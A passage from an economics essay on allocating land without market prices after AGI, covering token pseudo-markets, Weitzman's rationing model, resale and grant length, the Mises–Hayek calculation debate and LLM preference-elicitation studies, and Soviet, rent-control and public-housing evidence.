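Ann spends her whole token on Shore. For Ben and Cal, Shore is worth 55/45 as much as Hill. If Shore's price were less than 55/45 of Hill's, they would spend everything on Shore and nobody would buy Hill. If it were more, they would spend everything on Hill, and Ann's one token wouldn't buy all of Shore. The prices must therefore be in the ratio 55 to 45. They must also add up to 3, because there are three tokens to spend, so Shore's price is 1.65 and Hill's is 1.35. Ann's token buys her a 1/1.65, or 61%, chance of getting Shore.

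In effect, Ann swaps the lottery's one-third chance of Hill for an extra 27% chance of Shore. Ann loses 3.3 and gains 24.5, which raises Ann's expected value from 33.3 to 54.5. Ben and Cal neither gain nor lose, because the prices match the rate at which they are just willing to trade. For them, what they receive and what they give up are both worth 15.

The rankings didn't show that Ann cares almost entirely about Shore, while Ben and Cal would be nearly as happy with Hill. Tokens do show this, because buying more of one chance means giving up some of another. They don't show whether Ann wants Shore more than Ben does in absolute terms, since the result would have been the same if Ann had reported 900, 100 and 0. An authority that wants to favour people in greater need has to decide separately who they are, then give them more tokens or let them buy at lower prices, as *A Pseudo-Market Approach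 to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) proposes.

All three could have bought the chances that Ann bought, so nobody envies anyone else before the draw. Whoever ends up with Town may still feel envious afterwards. Sometimes everyone gains. In an example from Hylland and Zeckhauser, two people value three positions at 100, 10 and 0, and a third values them at 100, 80 and 0. Choosing in random order gives them expected values of 36.7, 36.7 and 60. Equal tokens give the third person the second position and each of the others an even chance of the first, which raises the expected values to 50, 50 and 80.

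People in a small group can sometimes gain by lying about how much they value each option. Hylland and Zeckhauser describe three people who all value the first position at 100 and the last at 0, but value the middle one at 90, 60 and 10. If the person who values it at 60 claims a value of about 77, the price of the first position falls from 1.88 tokens to 1.69, and that person's expected value rises from 53.3 to 55.0. With 81 people and 27 places of each kind, a person with those same values would lose by lying. Such large numbers are harder to get with land, because every site is different. An authority could reduce the gain from lying by grouping similar plots, so that many people compete for "a shore plot", and then drawing lots within each group.

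Most people also want combinations, such as a plot with a share of water and a workshop nearby. Exactly equal budgets can then leave no workable price. If two people have 100 tokens each and both will spend everything on the one plot with an orchard, both can afford it at a price of 100 and neither can at 101. If one of them has 101 tokens, only that person can afford it at 101. In *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, Budish (2011) showed that slightly unequal budgets make an approximate solution possible. Some envy may remain, but removing a single item from the envied person's bundle would always end it.

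The Wharton business school has used a version of Budish's method to assign about 1,700 students to up to 350 courses a semester. Students had been dissatisfied with Wharton's earlier auction, in which they bid fake money. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the new system, in which students report what they want and a computer buys courses for them. Surveys found that students were more satisfied and thought the results fairer.

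Budish's method can put a few too many people in a course, and Wharton had to add steps to correct this. A course planned for 36 students may be able to take 40, but two families can't both have the plot with the orchard. The method would therefore be harder to apply to land than its success at Wharton suggests.

Unlike the other rules, tokens keep scarcity prices, which an authority could use when deciding, for example, where to build a road.

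### When rationing beats market prices

The usual argument for market prices is that scarce things go to the people who want them most. The usual reply is that they go to the people with most money. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, worked out when each argument wins. In the model, a person facing a price p buys

A − Bλp + ε

units. A and B are the same for everyone. The person's need, ε, is positive for those who need more than average and negative for those who need less. The last term, λ, is how much an extra unit of money matters to the person, so it is high for the poor and low for the rich. It averages 1. Weitzman's ideal is to give each person what they would buy if all incomes were the same, and the score of any method is the average squared distance from that ideal.

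Suppose there are 10 units of land per household, A is 20 and B is 1, so the market price is 10. Half the households need 2 units more than average and the other half need 2 fewer. λ is 0.5 for the rich and 1.5 for the poor when incomes are far apart, and 0.9 and 1.1 when incomes are close.

| Household | Ideal | Equal ration | Market, wide income gap | Market, narrow income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
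| Rich, high need | 12 | 10 | 17 | 13 |
| Rich, low need | 8 | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| Poor, high need | 12 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Poor, low need | 8 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |

With a wide income gap, a rich household that needs little land gets almost twice as much as a poor one that needs a lot, and equal rations do far better. With a narrow gap, the market does better because it responds to differences in need. In general, market prices win by

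(variance of ε) − B²p²(variance of λ)

and rationing wins when this is negative.

The model covers only who gets the land, not what happens to the money buyers pay in a market, which Weitzman warned might be "the most relevant consideration of all". Sharing that money equally would narrow the income gap and so improve the market's score. Weitzman thought the model suited "natural right goods", such as basic food, shelter and medical care, whose fair distribution people value for its own sake. These seem to include a modest home, but probably not a second home by the sea.

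Akbarpour and colleagues model an authority that has other uses for any revenue it raises. It can't see how much a person needs help, but it can see a label, such as low recorded income, and can learn what people are willing to pay. In this model, the authority should give some plots away by lottery if everyone in the labelled group wants a plot, it can't send the group cash, and money would do more good in the group's hands than in the authority's budget.

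Giving *every* plot away at random is best only under stricter conditions. Suppose the plots differ in quality, bids for the best one are spread evenly between 100 and 300, and money matters equally to everyone in the group. Selling that plot to the top bidder raises 300, while giving it away at random creates 200 of value on average. A lottery for everything is best only if money does at least 1.5 times as much good in the group's hands as in the authority's budget. If bids run only from 180 to 220, the threshold falls to 1.1, because it hardly matters who gets which plot. A fully random allocation is never best if the authority can send cash to the same group.

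Low bids can also justify some rationing when there is no useful label. Someone who offers $50,000 for a good house when another person offers $500,000 is probably poorer, so rationing makes sense. It doesn't make sense for cinema tickets, because someone who offers $1 when another person offers $10 probably just doesn't want to see the film. For public housing, Akbarpour and colleagues suggest allocating the plainest homes by lottery at a low price and charging progressively more for better ones. They would usually auction resources that companies want, such as spectrum and oil leases, since public revenue normally does more good than extra profit for the bidders. The same reasoning supports auctioning data-centre sites and keeping lotteries for places where people live.

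### When income no longer reflects work

Many economists would reply that a government worried about the poor should tax incomes and leave the price of land alone. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, find that this is right for a good if getting richer doesn't change what people would pay for it, the government cares only about differences in earning ability, and taste for the good is unrelated to that ability. Land surely fails the first condition, since rich people pay more for homes partly because they are rich.

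The model includes people who can't earn anything, which makes it a rough guide to life after AGI. When those people also need a minimum amount of other goods, the best policy subsidises small amounts of the good being allocated and taxes large amounts. For land, that could mean a cheap first home and a surcharge on the second.

One way AGI could change the argument is by making market prices fairer. In the model, the need to keep people working limits how much the government can redistribute. If nobody worked for a living, that limit would disappear, and a government could make incomes nearly equal by taxing capital and land. Market prices would then do well by Weitzman's test. Ordinary money would be close to an equal token budget, with the advantage that people who didn't care about land could spend it on something else.

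But if the government doesn't redistribute, bids for land will mostly reflect who owned robots at the start, and the case for rationing becomes much stronger. It also becomes harder to argue against rationing on the grounds that high bidders earned their advantage. *Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) likewise finds that price controls can be worthwhile, despite the rationing they cause, when there is high inequality among buyers or among sellers.

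So lotteries and tokens are most useful where redistribution has failed, but a government too weak to tax the owners of robots may also be too weak to stop them from taking the best beaches. This objection isn't decisive, because a town can often decide who uses its land without any power over national taxes, and Akbarpour and colleagues cite survey evidence that Americans support in-kind help much more strongly than cash transfers.

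A town would probably have to run its lottery alongside a private land market. In *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution*, Kang and Watt (2024) find that a private alternative limits how much a public programme can redistribute but also strengthens the case for having the programme.

### Whether recipients may resell

Suppose Cal wins Shore in the lottery and a billionaire offers to buy it. A sale would make both of them better off. Weitzman accepted this argument for letting people sell ration tickets, but noted that the good might then not reach the people who need it most. If the lottery was meant to give Cal a fair share of the land's value, he should be free to sell. But a sale would defeat the lottery's purpose if it was meant to stop wealth from determining who lives by the sea.

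Resale greatly affects efficiency. Che and colleagues compare a market, a lottery with resale and a lottery without it when some people can't afford what they value. Suppose there are enough plots for a quarter of the population, and that the value people put on a plot and the money they have are unrelated and each spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average value of a plot to its final holder |
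|---|---|
| Free lottery, no resale | 50 |
| Market | 75 |
| Free lottery with resale | 78 |
| Plots go to those who value them most | 87.5 |

The market price is 50, so somebody who values a plot at 95 but has only 40 can't buy one. In the lottery, that person has a one-in-four chance of winning a plot and would keep it, while winners who value their plots less would sell. This lottery does better than the market because it gives some poor people a plot to keep or sell. According to Kim and Lee's *Assigning Property Rights to Scarce Resources when Individual Wealth Levels are Observable*, giving the plots to the poorest people first and allowing resale does even better.

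Resale also attracts people who have no use for a plot. When US regulators gave away mobile-phone licences by lottery, they received nearly 400,000 applications. Che and colleagues prove that as the number of such speculators grows, the advantage over the market disappears, even under the best rules the authority can design. AI agents would make speculation easier, since anyone could use them to enter every lottery in the world.

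One way to deter speculators is to ban resale for a time. Suppose the authority charges lottery winners 40 for a plot that will always sell for 100, and winners can't rent it out. At an interest rate of 5%, a speculator would only break even if the ban lasted about 19 years. At 30%, a ban of about three and a half years is enough. But if the plot is free, or if its price is expected to rise as fast as the interest rate, no temporary ban will make speculation unprofitable. A small charge may therefore protect poor applicants better than a free lottery, provided they can afford it.

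The authority could also let people swap plots but not sell them. Ben could swap Shore for Hill if his plans changed, though officials would have to watch for secret payments. Swaps would correct some of the lottery's poor matches without letting a billionaire buy up the coast.

### Whether grants should be permanent or expire

Permanent grants fit poorly with the idea of a common inheritance. If everyone alive in 2040 enters a lottery for land and keeps what they win, people born in 2041 inherit only what their parents won. Expiring grants let later generations take part, and they let the authority correct mistakes such as Georgia's badly sized lots.

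The best length for a grant depends on what people use the land for. If 10,000 households want the 50 beach houses and each grant lasts ten years, five houses come free in an average year. Over 60 years that makes 300 grants, enough for only 3% of households even if nobody wins twice. On the same assumption, one-year grants would reach 30% of households, and one-week grants would let every household have a turn about every four years. Short grants suit holiday houses but would work badly for ordinary homes, where people want to keep their neighbours and their children's school.

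Short grants also discourage improvements. Someone who must leave in three years won't plant an orchard that takes eight to bear fruit. The authority can promise to pay for whatever the holder leaves behind, but it then needs the same kind of assessor as a land value tax. Cheap robot labour would reduce this problem for buildings, since a new household could replace a house cheaply, but it wouldn't compensate someone for losing a garden they had tended for twenty years.

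Grants based on need are also hard to adjust when needs change. If a family keeps its home only while it remains in need, it has a reason to hide any improvement in its circumstances. If it keeps the home for life, a family that needed four bedrooms in 2040 may still have them in 2070, when only one person lives there. A compromise would guarantee the family a home in the same neighbourhood, but not necessarily the same home. Groups that share pasture or fishing grounds often work out rules of this kind themselves.

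## Whether AI could supply the knowledge that prices carry

An authority that allocates land, whether by need or by a national plan, has to find out what it gives up with each choice. In a market, the rent on the harbour hectare carries that information. Whether AI could supply it without a market depends on what sort of knowledge it is. Two economists set out the main arguments long before useful computers existed.

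### Mises and Hayek

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that without trade in land and machines, planners have no common unit for comparing ways of producing things. He accepted that they could choose what to produce. They would know that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and could decide whether they preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil. He thought they would struggle to find the most economical way to produce what they chose. In one of his examples, planners must choose between harnessing a river for electricity, extending a coal mine, and making better use of the coal already being mined.

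Suppose the river scheme takes 10 units of steel and 5 of land, while the mine takes 4 of steel and 9 of land for the same amount of power. If a unit of land is worth 2 units of steel, the river scheme uses less in total, the equivalent of 20 units of steel against 22. If a unit of land is worth 1 unit of steel, the mine uses less, 13 against 15. In a market, people set this rate by bidding for land and steel. Mises thought nothing else could set it, because people's judgments of value only rank things and don't measure them.

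Kantorovich's shadow prices supply part of the knowledge that market prices carry, since they give a planner a rate of exchange between land and water without any trade. But to calculate them, the planner first needs to know which activities are possible, what each one uses and what each one is worth.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, denied that anyone could have such a list. He granted that a person with complete information could work out the best use of everything by logic alone. But much of the knowledge that matters is of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is standing idle. These circumstances keep changing, and official statistics leave them out because statisticians lump together things that differ in location and quality.

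Prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it. In Hayek's example, people use less tin when its price rises without needing to know why it rose, just as the glasshouse manager saves water without knowing about the chip plant.

Hayek also thought that even a single mind with all the facts about a small economy would have to attach a number to each scarce resource, because it couldn't rework the whole plan after every small change. On his view, a planner with perfect knowledge could do without a market but would still need scarcity prices.

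A planner without market prices would therefore have to calculate the plan, gather facts about resources, learn what people want, get honest reports from people who would gain by lying, and discover uses nobody has tried. AI helps much more with some of these tasks than with others.

### Calculating the plan

The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long the calculation would take. According to Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the best methods for linear programming need a number of steps proportional to at most

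(m + n)<sup>3/2</sup> × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits on resources, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, the time grows as n<sup>3.5</sup>, so a problem 1,000 times as large takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a desktop computer could plan 12 million quantities in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With 1,000 locations, the plan has 12 billion quantities and takes about a thousand years to calculate. Accepting an error of one in a thousand instead of one in a million would only halve the time.

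The estimate is less damaging to planning than it looks. A million computers that shared the work perfectly would finish in about eight hours, although such calculations can rarely be divided that well. The formula is also an upper limit, and real economies might be structured in ways that make them easier to plan. Shalizi doubted this because every industry needs labour, so the calculations for each industry depend on those for the others. After AGI, energy and computing power would probably link them in the same way. Methods that don't guarantee the best plan are often much faster, and a market doesn't guarantee it either.

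Fixed costs are harder to handle. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs about the same whether the plane is full or nearly empty, so the planner has to decide whether to run it at all. No general method solves large problems of this kind quickly. But Shalizi points out that fixed costs also undermine the standard proof that markets are efficient, so they don't clearly favour either planning or markets.

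### Gathering the facts

A central computer can now track half-empty ships and idle machines, which Hayek used as examples of local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is turning more and more local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere. A shopkeeper once knew far better than any executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this sort of thing from its sales records. As early as the 1980s, a computer system at the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

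Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a head office and two local managers to work out who should own local assets such as shops. They reach Hayek's conclusion using modern economics. If a manager's knowledge can't be passed on to anyone else, the manager should own the shop, because ownership rewards the effort of learning about the neighbourhood.

If AI can pass the knowledge to head office, the answer depends on two numbers. One is λ, the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when head office directs both shops together. The other is α, the share of that effort's value, without such coordination, that a manager could still obtain alone. Leaving out what is the same in both cases, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Head office always has a stronger incentive under central ownership, so central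 ownership is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

With an α of 0.2, for example, coordination has to make effort at least 60% more valuable.

A human head office can't follow every shop, however. If there are N similar shops and head office can attend to only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 shops and the same α, an office needs a λ above 12 if it can follow only ten of them, but only 1.2 if it has enough AI to follow all 100.

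The model gives good reason to think that AI could enlarge firms, but weaker reason to think that it could replace markets. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, is wary of extending the argument from firms to command economies, and points out that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. Much of a restaurant chain's unspoken expertise in marketing and supply is at head office. If AI gave that expertise to the owner of one restaurant, the owner might no longer need the chain. Walmart and Mrs. Fields also bought their supplies and rented their premises at market prices. Mises made a similar point in 1920, arguing that city-owned businesses could keep sensible accounts only because they traded with the private economy around them.

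Some knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave driving as an example, and cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* concedes that driving has been automated but argues that social judgment is different. A bank manager who senses that a borrower is in trouble is interpreting the borrower's manner, drawing on years of dealing with people. Any recording of the meeting would leave out whatever its designers thought unimportant.

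That is a fair warning about bad data, but it doesn't show that the gap is permanent. An AI that watched thousands of such meetings, and later learned which borrowers repaid, wouldn't need anybody to list the signs of trouble. Facts about land are mostly easier to record than a banker's hunches. Cosmos Institute mentions a farmer who knows that the southeast corner of a field drains poorly. A cheap sensor could detect that too, but it couldn't detect that the farmer is thinking of retiring.

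Good information also doesn't guarantee good decisions. The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in Project Syndicate in 2023 that Stalin had enough information to prevent the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, but used it to extract as much grain as possible.

### Learning what people want

In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling argues that computing is not the same as economic calculation, because opportunity costs depend on people's preferences and a computer can't discover those costs until people supply their preferences. This seems right, but an AI could still ask people what they prefer. *Elicitation* means getting people to reveal what they want and how much they want it, and in 2025 two research teams tested whether language models could do this with less effort from them.

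*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to improve Course Match, the system that buys courses for Wharton's students. Students fill in a form with a value for each course and adjustments for courses that go well or badly together, and they often make mistakes. The experiment used simulated students with known preferences, who made mistakes about as often as people had in a laboratory. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, described each student's preferences in a paragraph without numbers. The same model, in a separate role, read the paragraph and answered about 300 questions on which of two timetables the student would prefer. The system used those answers to correct its estimate of the student's preferences.

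| What the system learned from | Value of the student's courses, compared with the form alone |
|---|---|
| Form, plus 20 questions answered by the student | +14.2% |
| Form, plus one paragraph and a model that reasoned step by step | +19.3% |
| Form, plus one paragraph and a model that answered directly | +3.3% (could be chance) |

So a single paragraph did at least as well as 20 questions. But the model that reasoned step by step still got more than a quarter of its answers wrong, and 26% of students ended up with worse courses than the form alone would have given them. Most of the gain came from correcting mistakes students had made on the form. When Soumalias and colleagues halved the settings that control those mistakes, the gain fell to about 4%, which could be due to chance. In another test, with artificial answers that were right only 55% of the time, students lost 14%.

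Accuracy is unlikely to remain the main problem. In a pilot, a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, got over 80% of the answers right before the team stopped because of the cost, and models have improved greatly since. A more important limitation is that every course had unlimited seats, so no student's choice reduced what was available to others.

*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) did include scarcity. In its auctions, 27 simulated bidders, in groups of three, competed for six items such as tablets and headphones. Each bidder had an AI agent that asked it questions and bid for it. A standard method, which asks only about particular bundles and prices, took ten exchanges between bidder and agent to reach 75% of the highest possible total value. A language model that also guessed the values of bundles it hadn't asked about took four, and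 one that began with an open question took two.

The guesses helped find approximate values quickly, but not exact ones. To learn a bidder's values exactly, a hybrid that started with the language model and then switched to the standard method needed about ten more exchanges than the standard method alone. The result may also overstate the language model's ability, because GPT-4o mini played both the bidders and their agents, and a model may be unusually good at predicting another copy's answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave broadly similar values when it played the bidders, which somewhat eases this concern, but neither team tested its method on real people.

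Real people may also be unsure what they want. Someone who asks for a quiet street may discover after a month that they miss the noise. Huang and colleagues also added up values in dollars, so a bidder with more money could count for more, as in an ordinary auction.

Even so, this kind of AI could make some forms of planning much more practical. Shalizi worried that citizens could only vote on summaries of a national plan, leaving officials to fill in the details according to their own preferences. A personal AI that understood its owner well could read all ten million lines of the plan and object on the owner's behalf to specific items, such as a bus depot next door. That would make Neurath's idea of choosing between whole plans more realistic. The planner would still have to decide which of several million objections to accept.

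### Getting honest answers

Two families who want the same house can gain by lying, unlike simulated students with unlimited seats. Cockshott and Cottrell, who favour planning, acknowledge this in a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*. They say planners need the right computers and must also give people a reason to report accurately. Shalizi considers lying a more serious problem than random errors, because statistical methods can cope with errors that average out.

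Huang and colleagues assume that bidders are truthful. They suggest that bidders who describe their wishes in ordinary language may find it hard to work out which lie would benefit them. That difficulty probably wouldn't last once bidders had capable AIs to write their answers.

AI can help most where there is a fact to check. Suppose someone can win a plot of land worth 100 by falsely claiming to need it. The authority catches one false claim in five, takes back the plot and fines the claimant. The fine must be at least 400 to remove the expected gain from lying. If AI lets the authority catch four in five, a fine of 25 is enough. The lower fine also does less harm to honest people, whom the authority will sometimes punish by mistake.

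Where there is no such fact, as when people say how much they would enjoy a view, the authority can make exaggeration costly instead. If the public owns the harbour hectare, the authority can ask each prospective user what the site is worth to them, give it to whoever names the highest figure, and charge that user the second-highest figure. The factory's operator truthfully says 50, wins, and pays the 40 that the developer of the flats named. Saying 1,000 wouldn't have changed the price. If the developer had said 60, they would have won but paid 50 for a site worth 40 to them.

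The charge of 40 is the opportunity cost of the site, so the authority has brought back a scarcity price to get honest answers. It could charge tokens instead of money, provided people also want to spend tokens on other things. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the need for such a charge, any more than it makes private bargaining honest. If an AI could infer people's wishes from their messages and movements, it wouldn't have to ask, but people could use their own AIs to disguise their wishes, and many would hate the surveillance.

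### Discovering uses nobody has tried

Sony's market research in the 1970s found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. Cosmos Institute argues that nobody could have predicted its success from any amount of data, because people came to want a Walkman partly by seeing one. The same is true of some uses of land. Few people could have said how much they would like living in an old warehouse before anyone had converted one.

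Many opponents of planning now rest their case mainly on the market's role in discovery. Boettke and Candela, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023), warn that assuming away change to make planning look feasible also assumes away economic growth. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, finds Mises's and Hayek's own reasons too unclear to defeat the case for AI planning, and proposes that the real problem is a planned economy's lack of entrepreneurs. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, makes the related argument that although language models learn from records of market economies, which summarise past choices, only competitive bidding reveals what the alternatives would have been worth.

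The word "only" is an overstatement, since shadow prices can show this without bidding. The argument is much stronger for activities that aren't on the planner's list.

AI can certainly add to what people know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of protein structures, which AI has predicted and no human could feasibly have worked out. But a protein has its shape before anyone predicts it, whereas demand for a new kind of neighbourhood may not exist until somebody builds one. A planner would therefore sometimes have to experiment, however clever it was.

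A planner can also set aside land for experiments, for instance by reserving one site in twenty. But a single planner makes only one judgment about which experiments deserve a site. Suppose any one investor has a 10% chance of backing an odd but excellent idea. An inventor who can approach ten investors who judge independently has a 65% chance that at least one says yes, compared with 10% for an inventor who can approach only one planner, if that planner is as likely to say yes as any one investor. Ten copies of the same AI would not improve the inventor's chances if they all made the same judgment.

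Private markets could also lose this advantage. Acemoglu calls "AI socialism" a superficial answer to Hayek, who cared about how information is created as much as how it is used. But Acemoglu also warns that a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. If all ten investors consult that model, the inventor's chance falls back towards 10%. Variety among the AIs used to judge new ideas may therefore matter more than whether their owners are public or private.

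### When everyone has AI

If a planner had AI, firms and households would have it too, and they would invent products, change their plans and respond to each other much faster than they do now. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list this among the forces that work against central control, because machines would increase the number of situations a planner has to consider.

By Shalizi's formula, if AI firms make ten times as many products, the plan takes about 3,000 times as much calculation. Computers that are 1,000 times faster would let a planner handle only about seven times as many products.

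Private agents would also react to the planner. If an authority announced that it would allocate water by forecast need, every firm's AI would look for ways to raise the forecast of that firm's need. Traders in a market face clever opponents too, but each trader has to follow only the few prices that affect its own business, and a trader that guesses wrong loses mostly its own money.

A government could avoid surprises by banning private AI firms, but it would also lose most of their discoveries. If it instead let many AI ventures experiment freely, it would need some way to tell them what land and energy are worth elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may work better during rapid change, but they expect central control to grow in the long run as machines exchange and process information faster.

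### Whether land is easier to plan than everything else

Land looks like one of the easiest things to plan. The number of plots hardly changes, satellites can photograph all of them, and the planner doesn't have to persuade anyone to produce more. If the rest of the economy still uses markets, the planner can look up what a factory's products sell for and what a building costs, as Mises's city-owned businesses could. The planner then mostly needs to find out what places are worth to the people who live in them.

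The planner's task is much harder when the value of a plot depends on how neighbouring plots are used. With ten plots in a row and five possible uses for each, the planner would need 50 numbers if each plot's value depended only on its own use. If it also depended on the use of the plots next door, the planner would need 225 more, because each of the nine neighbouring pairs has 25 possible combinations. If every plot affected every other, the planner would have to compare nearly ten million arrangements.

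Market prices don't solve this problem well either. Suppose two neighbouring plots hold workshops worth 10 each. A home beside a workshop is worth only 6 because of the noise, but two homes side by side would be worth 15 each. Replacing just one workshop with a home would lower the total from 20 to 16, so nobody would do it. The price of a single plot doesn't show that replacing both would raise the total to 30. Tin doesn't have this problem, because a ton of it is equally useful whatever is stored next to it.

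Prices can also leave out what a project does to its surroundings. Mises admitted that the accounts of a waterworks would not include the beauty of a waterfall it spoiled, except through the loss of tourists.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model favours central control when coordination adds a lot of value, as it does here. An AI could search millions of layouts and ask people about the promising ones. It might offer the two plots as a pair and find that the workshops would pay up to 20 for them, while two families each value a home there at 15. Each family would like the other to pay most of the cost, so both have a reason to understate what a home there is worth to them.

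The rule that produced honest answers for the harbour hectare also works here if the authority charges each winner for the loss its presence causes everyone else. Without the first family, the best use of the plots would be the workshops, which are worth 20 to their owners. With the first family there, the second family gains 15 and nobody else benefits, so the first family pays the difference of 5. The second family pays 5 for the same reason. The public therefore collects 10 for land that the workshops would have rented for up to 20, which leaves it with up to 10 less to share out.

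## What happened when land and resources were allocated without market prices

For about seventy years, Soviet officials assigned the land of whole cities without taking bids. American authorities have capped rents, run waiting lists for public housing and given away radio licences by lottery, and in 2005 a food charity replaced its queue with a token currency. These cases partly test what an authority can do without market prices. Some of the failures came from slow computers or missing records, which AGI would fix, and others came from the rules themselves. Most of the failures involve *misallocation*, meaning that someone holds a resource that others would gain more from.

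### Soviet cities

The Soviet state owned all urban land, and officials assigned it according to fixed norms of need. The World Bank study *Cities Without Land Markets* (Bertaud and Renaud, 1995) measured the results using maps, satellite photographs and planning records. Its main comparison is between Moscow and Paris, each with about 9 million people living in rings around a single centre.

| | Moscow | Paris |
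|---|---|---|
| Share of built-up land used by industry | 31.5% | 5% |
| Median distance of residents from the centre | 10 km | 7 km |
| Population density further from the centre | Rises, and is twice as high at 15 km as in the centre | Falls |

Industry took a similarly small share in other market cities, 5% in Hong Kong and 6% in Seoul. It took 67% in the ring 7 to 8 km from the centre of Moscow.

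Many Soviet factories were sensibly built on the edge of town, but the city then grew past them. In a market city, the owner could have sold such a site to developers, built a newer plant further out and kept the difference. A Soviet factory paid nothing for its site and gained nothing by giving it up. Its managers also wanted plenty of space to store the large stocks of materials they needed to get through shortages.

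Housing went wrong for a related reason. The state judged its building firms by how much floor space they produced and how cheaply, and the firms didn't care where people wanted to live. Almost no land came free near the centre, so they built at the edge, and when land with pipes and roads ran short there, they built taller blocks. Moscow's flats therefore get newer towards the edge, from Stalin's time to Khrushchev's to Brezhnev's. In most cities, people get a larger plot or a pleasanter area in return for a long journey to work, but Moscow's outer residents got flats in tower blocks.

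Bertaud and Renaud estimate that cutting industry's share of Moscow's land to 10%, still twice the share in Paris, would free about 100 square kilometres of developed land.

Soviet institutes eventually tried to calculate land prices. In the late 1980s local governments needed money and decided to tax land use, so researchers scored each location for transport, infrastructure and environmental quality. Their values for Moscow fell from 4,000 roubles in the centre to 1,600 at 22 km, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, compared with the usual ratio of about 10 to 1 in market cities. The formulas typically left out demand. Bertaud and Renaud thought the results might improve a general plan but would be useless for choosing a site for a particular investment.

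Moscow's first market prices for land were further from the normal pattern than the planners' formula had been. When Muscovites began selling flats, the sales in early 1992 implied that land in the centre was worth only about 1.5 times as much as land 25 km away. Prices then adjusted quickly, and by the end of the year land 15 km out was worth 58% as much as land in the centre. Bertaud and Renaud suggest that the collapsing economy and unclear ownership had kept the early differences small. A government that switches to market prices during an upheaval may therefore have to wait a while for useful ones.

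### Rent control

Under rent control, flats still have a price, but it can't rise enough to bring demand down to supply, so landlords or luck decide who gets them. *The Social Costs of Rent Control Revisited* argues that when the controls are mild, they do more harm by putting the wrong people in the flats than by reducing the number of flats landlords supply, which is the standard objection to rent control.

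Suppose that at a rent of 1,000, landlords offer 100 flats and exactly 100 renters want them. Each cut of 10 in the rent removes one flat and adds one renter, and the keenest renter would pay 2,000. If the flats go at random to people who want one at the controlled rent, the losses are as follows:

| Maximum rent | Flats | People who want one | Loss from missing flats | Loss from the wrong tenants |
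|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 990 | 99 | 101 | 10 | 990 |
| 900 | 90 | 110 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The loss from missing flats is small at first because the first to disappear are those barely worth supplying. But as soon as there is a shortage, a flat can go to someone who would pay 995 instead of someone who would pay 2,000. Nobody can reduce the supply of bare land, so the whole loss there comes from misallocation.

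Rent-controlled apartments aren't really allocated at random, so the size of the loss has to be estimated from data. In *The Misallocation of Housing Under Rent Control*, Glaeser and Luttmer (2003) compared how much housing different kinds of household have relative to each other in New York and in places without rent control. If large families in free-market cities nearly always have more rooms than single people, but in New York many single people live in large apartments and many families in small ones, the difference suggests misallocation. They found that a significant fraction of New York's apartments seemed to be misallocated. In their 1997 working paper of the same title, they estimated the cost at $200 per apartment a year.

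That is less than $17 a month, which is modest. The estimate is probably too low in one respect, because the method can't detect a mismatch between two households of the same kind, such as two couples who would each prefer the other's neighbourhood. But it could be too high if New York's households differ from those elsewhere for reasons other than rent control. It also leaves out the value to tenants of knowing they can stay, which is usually why people support rent control.

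### Waiting lists for public housing

Tenants in American public housing pay 30% of their income in rent wherever they live, so rents don't show which homes people want most. Waiting times can provide some of this information when applicants choose which development to wait for, as they do in New York City. Miami instead offers applicants the first flat that comes free anywhere and removes them from the list if they refuse it.

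Waldinger (2021), in *Targeting In-Kind Transfers through Market Design*, studied these rules with data from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where applicants can choose. Somebody who picks a development with a longer wait reveals that they want it more than one with a shorter wait. Waldinger used such choices to estimate what applicants wanted, then simulated what would happen if Cambridge stopped letting them choose. Waldinger's 2019 draft reports these results:

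| | With choice | Without choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants living in their first-choice development | 52% | 8% |
| Average income of tenants | $18,252 | $16,903 |

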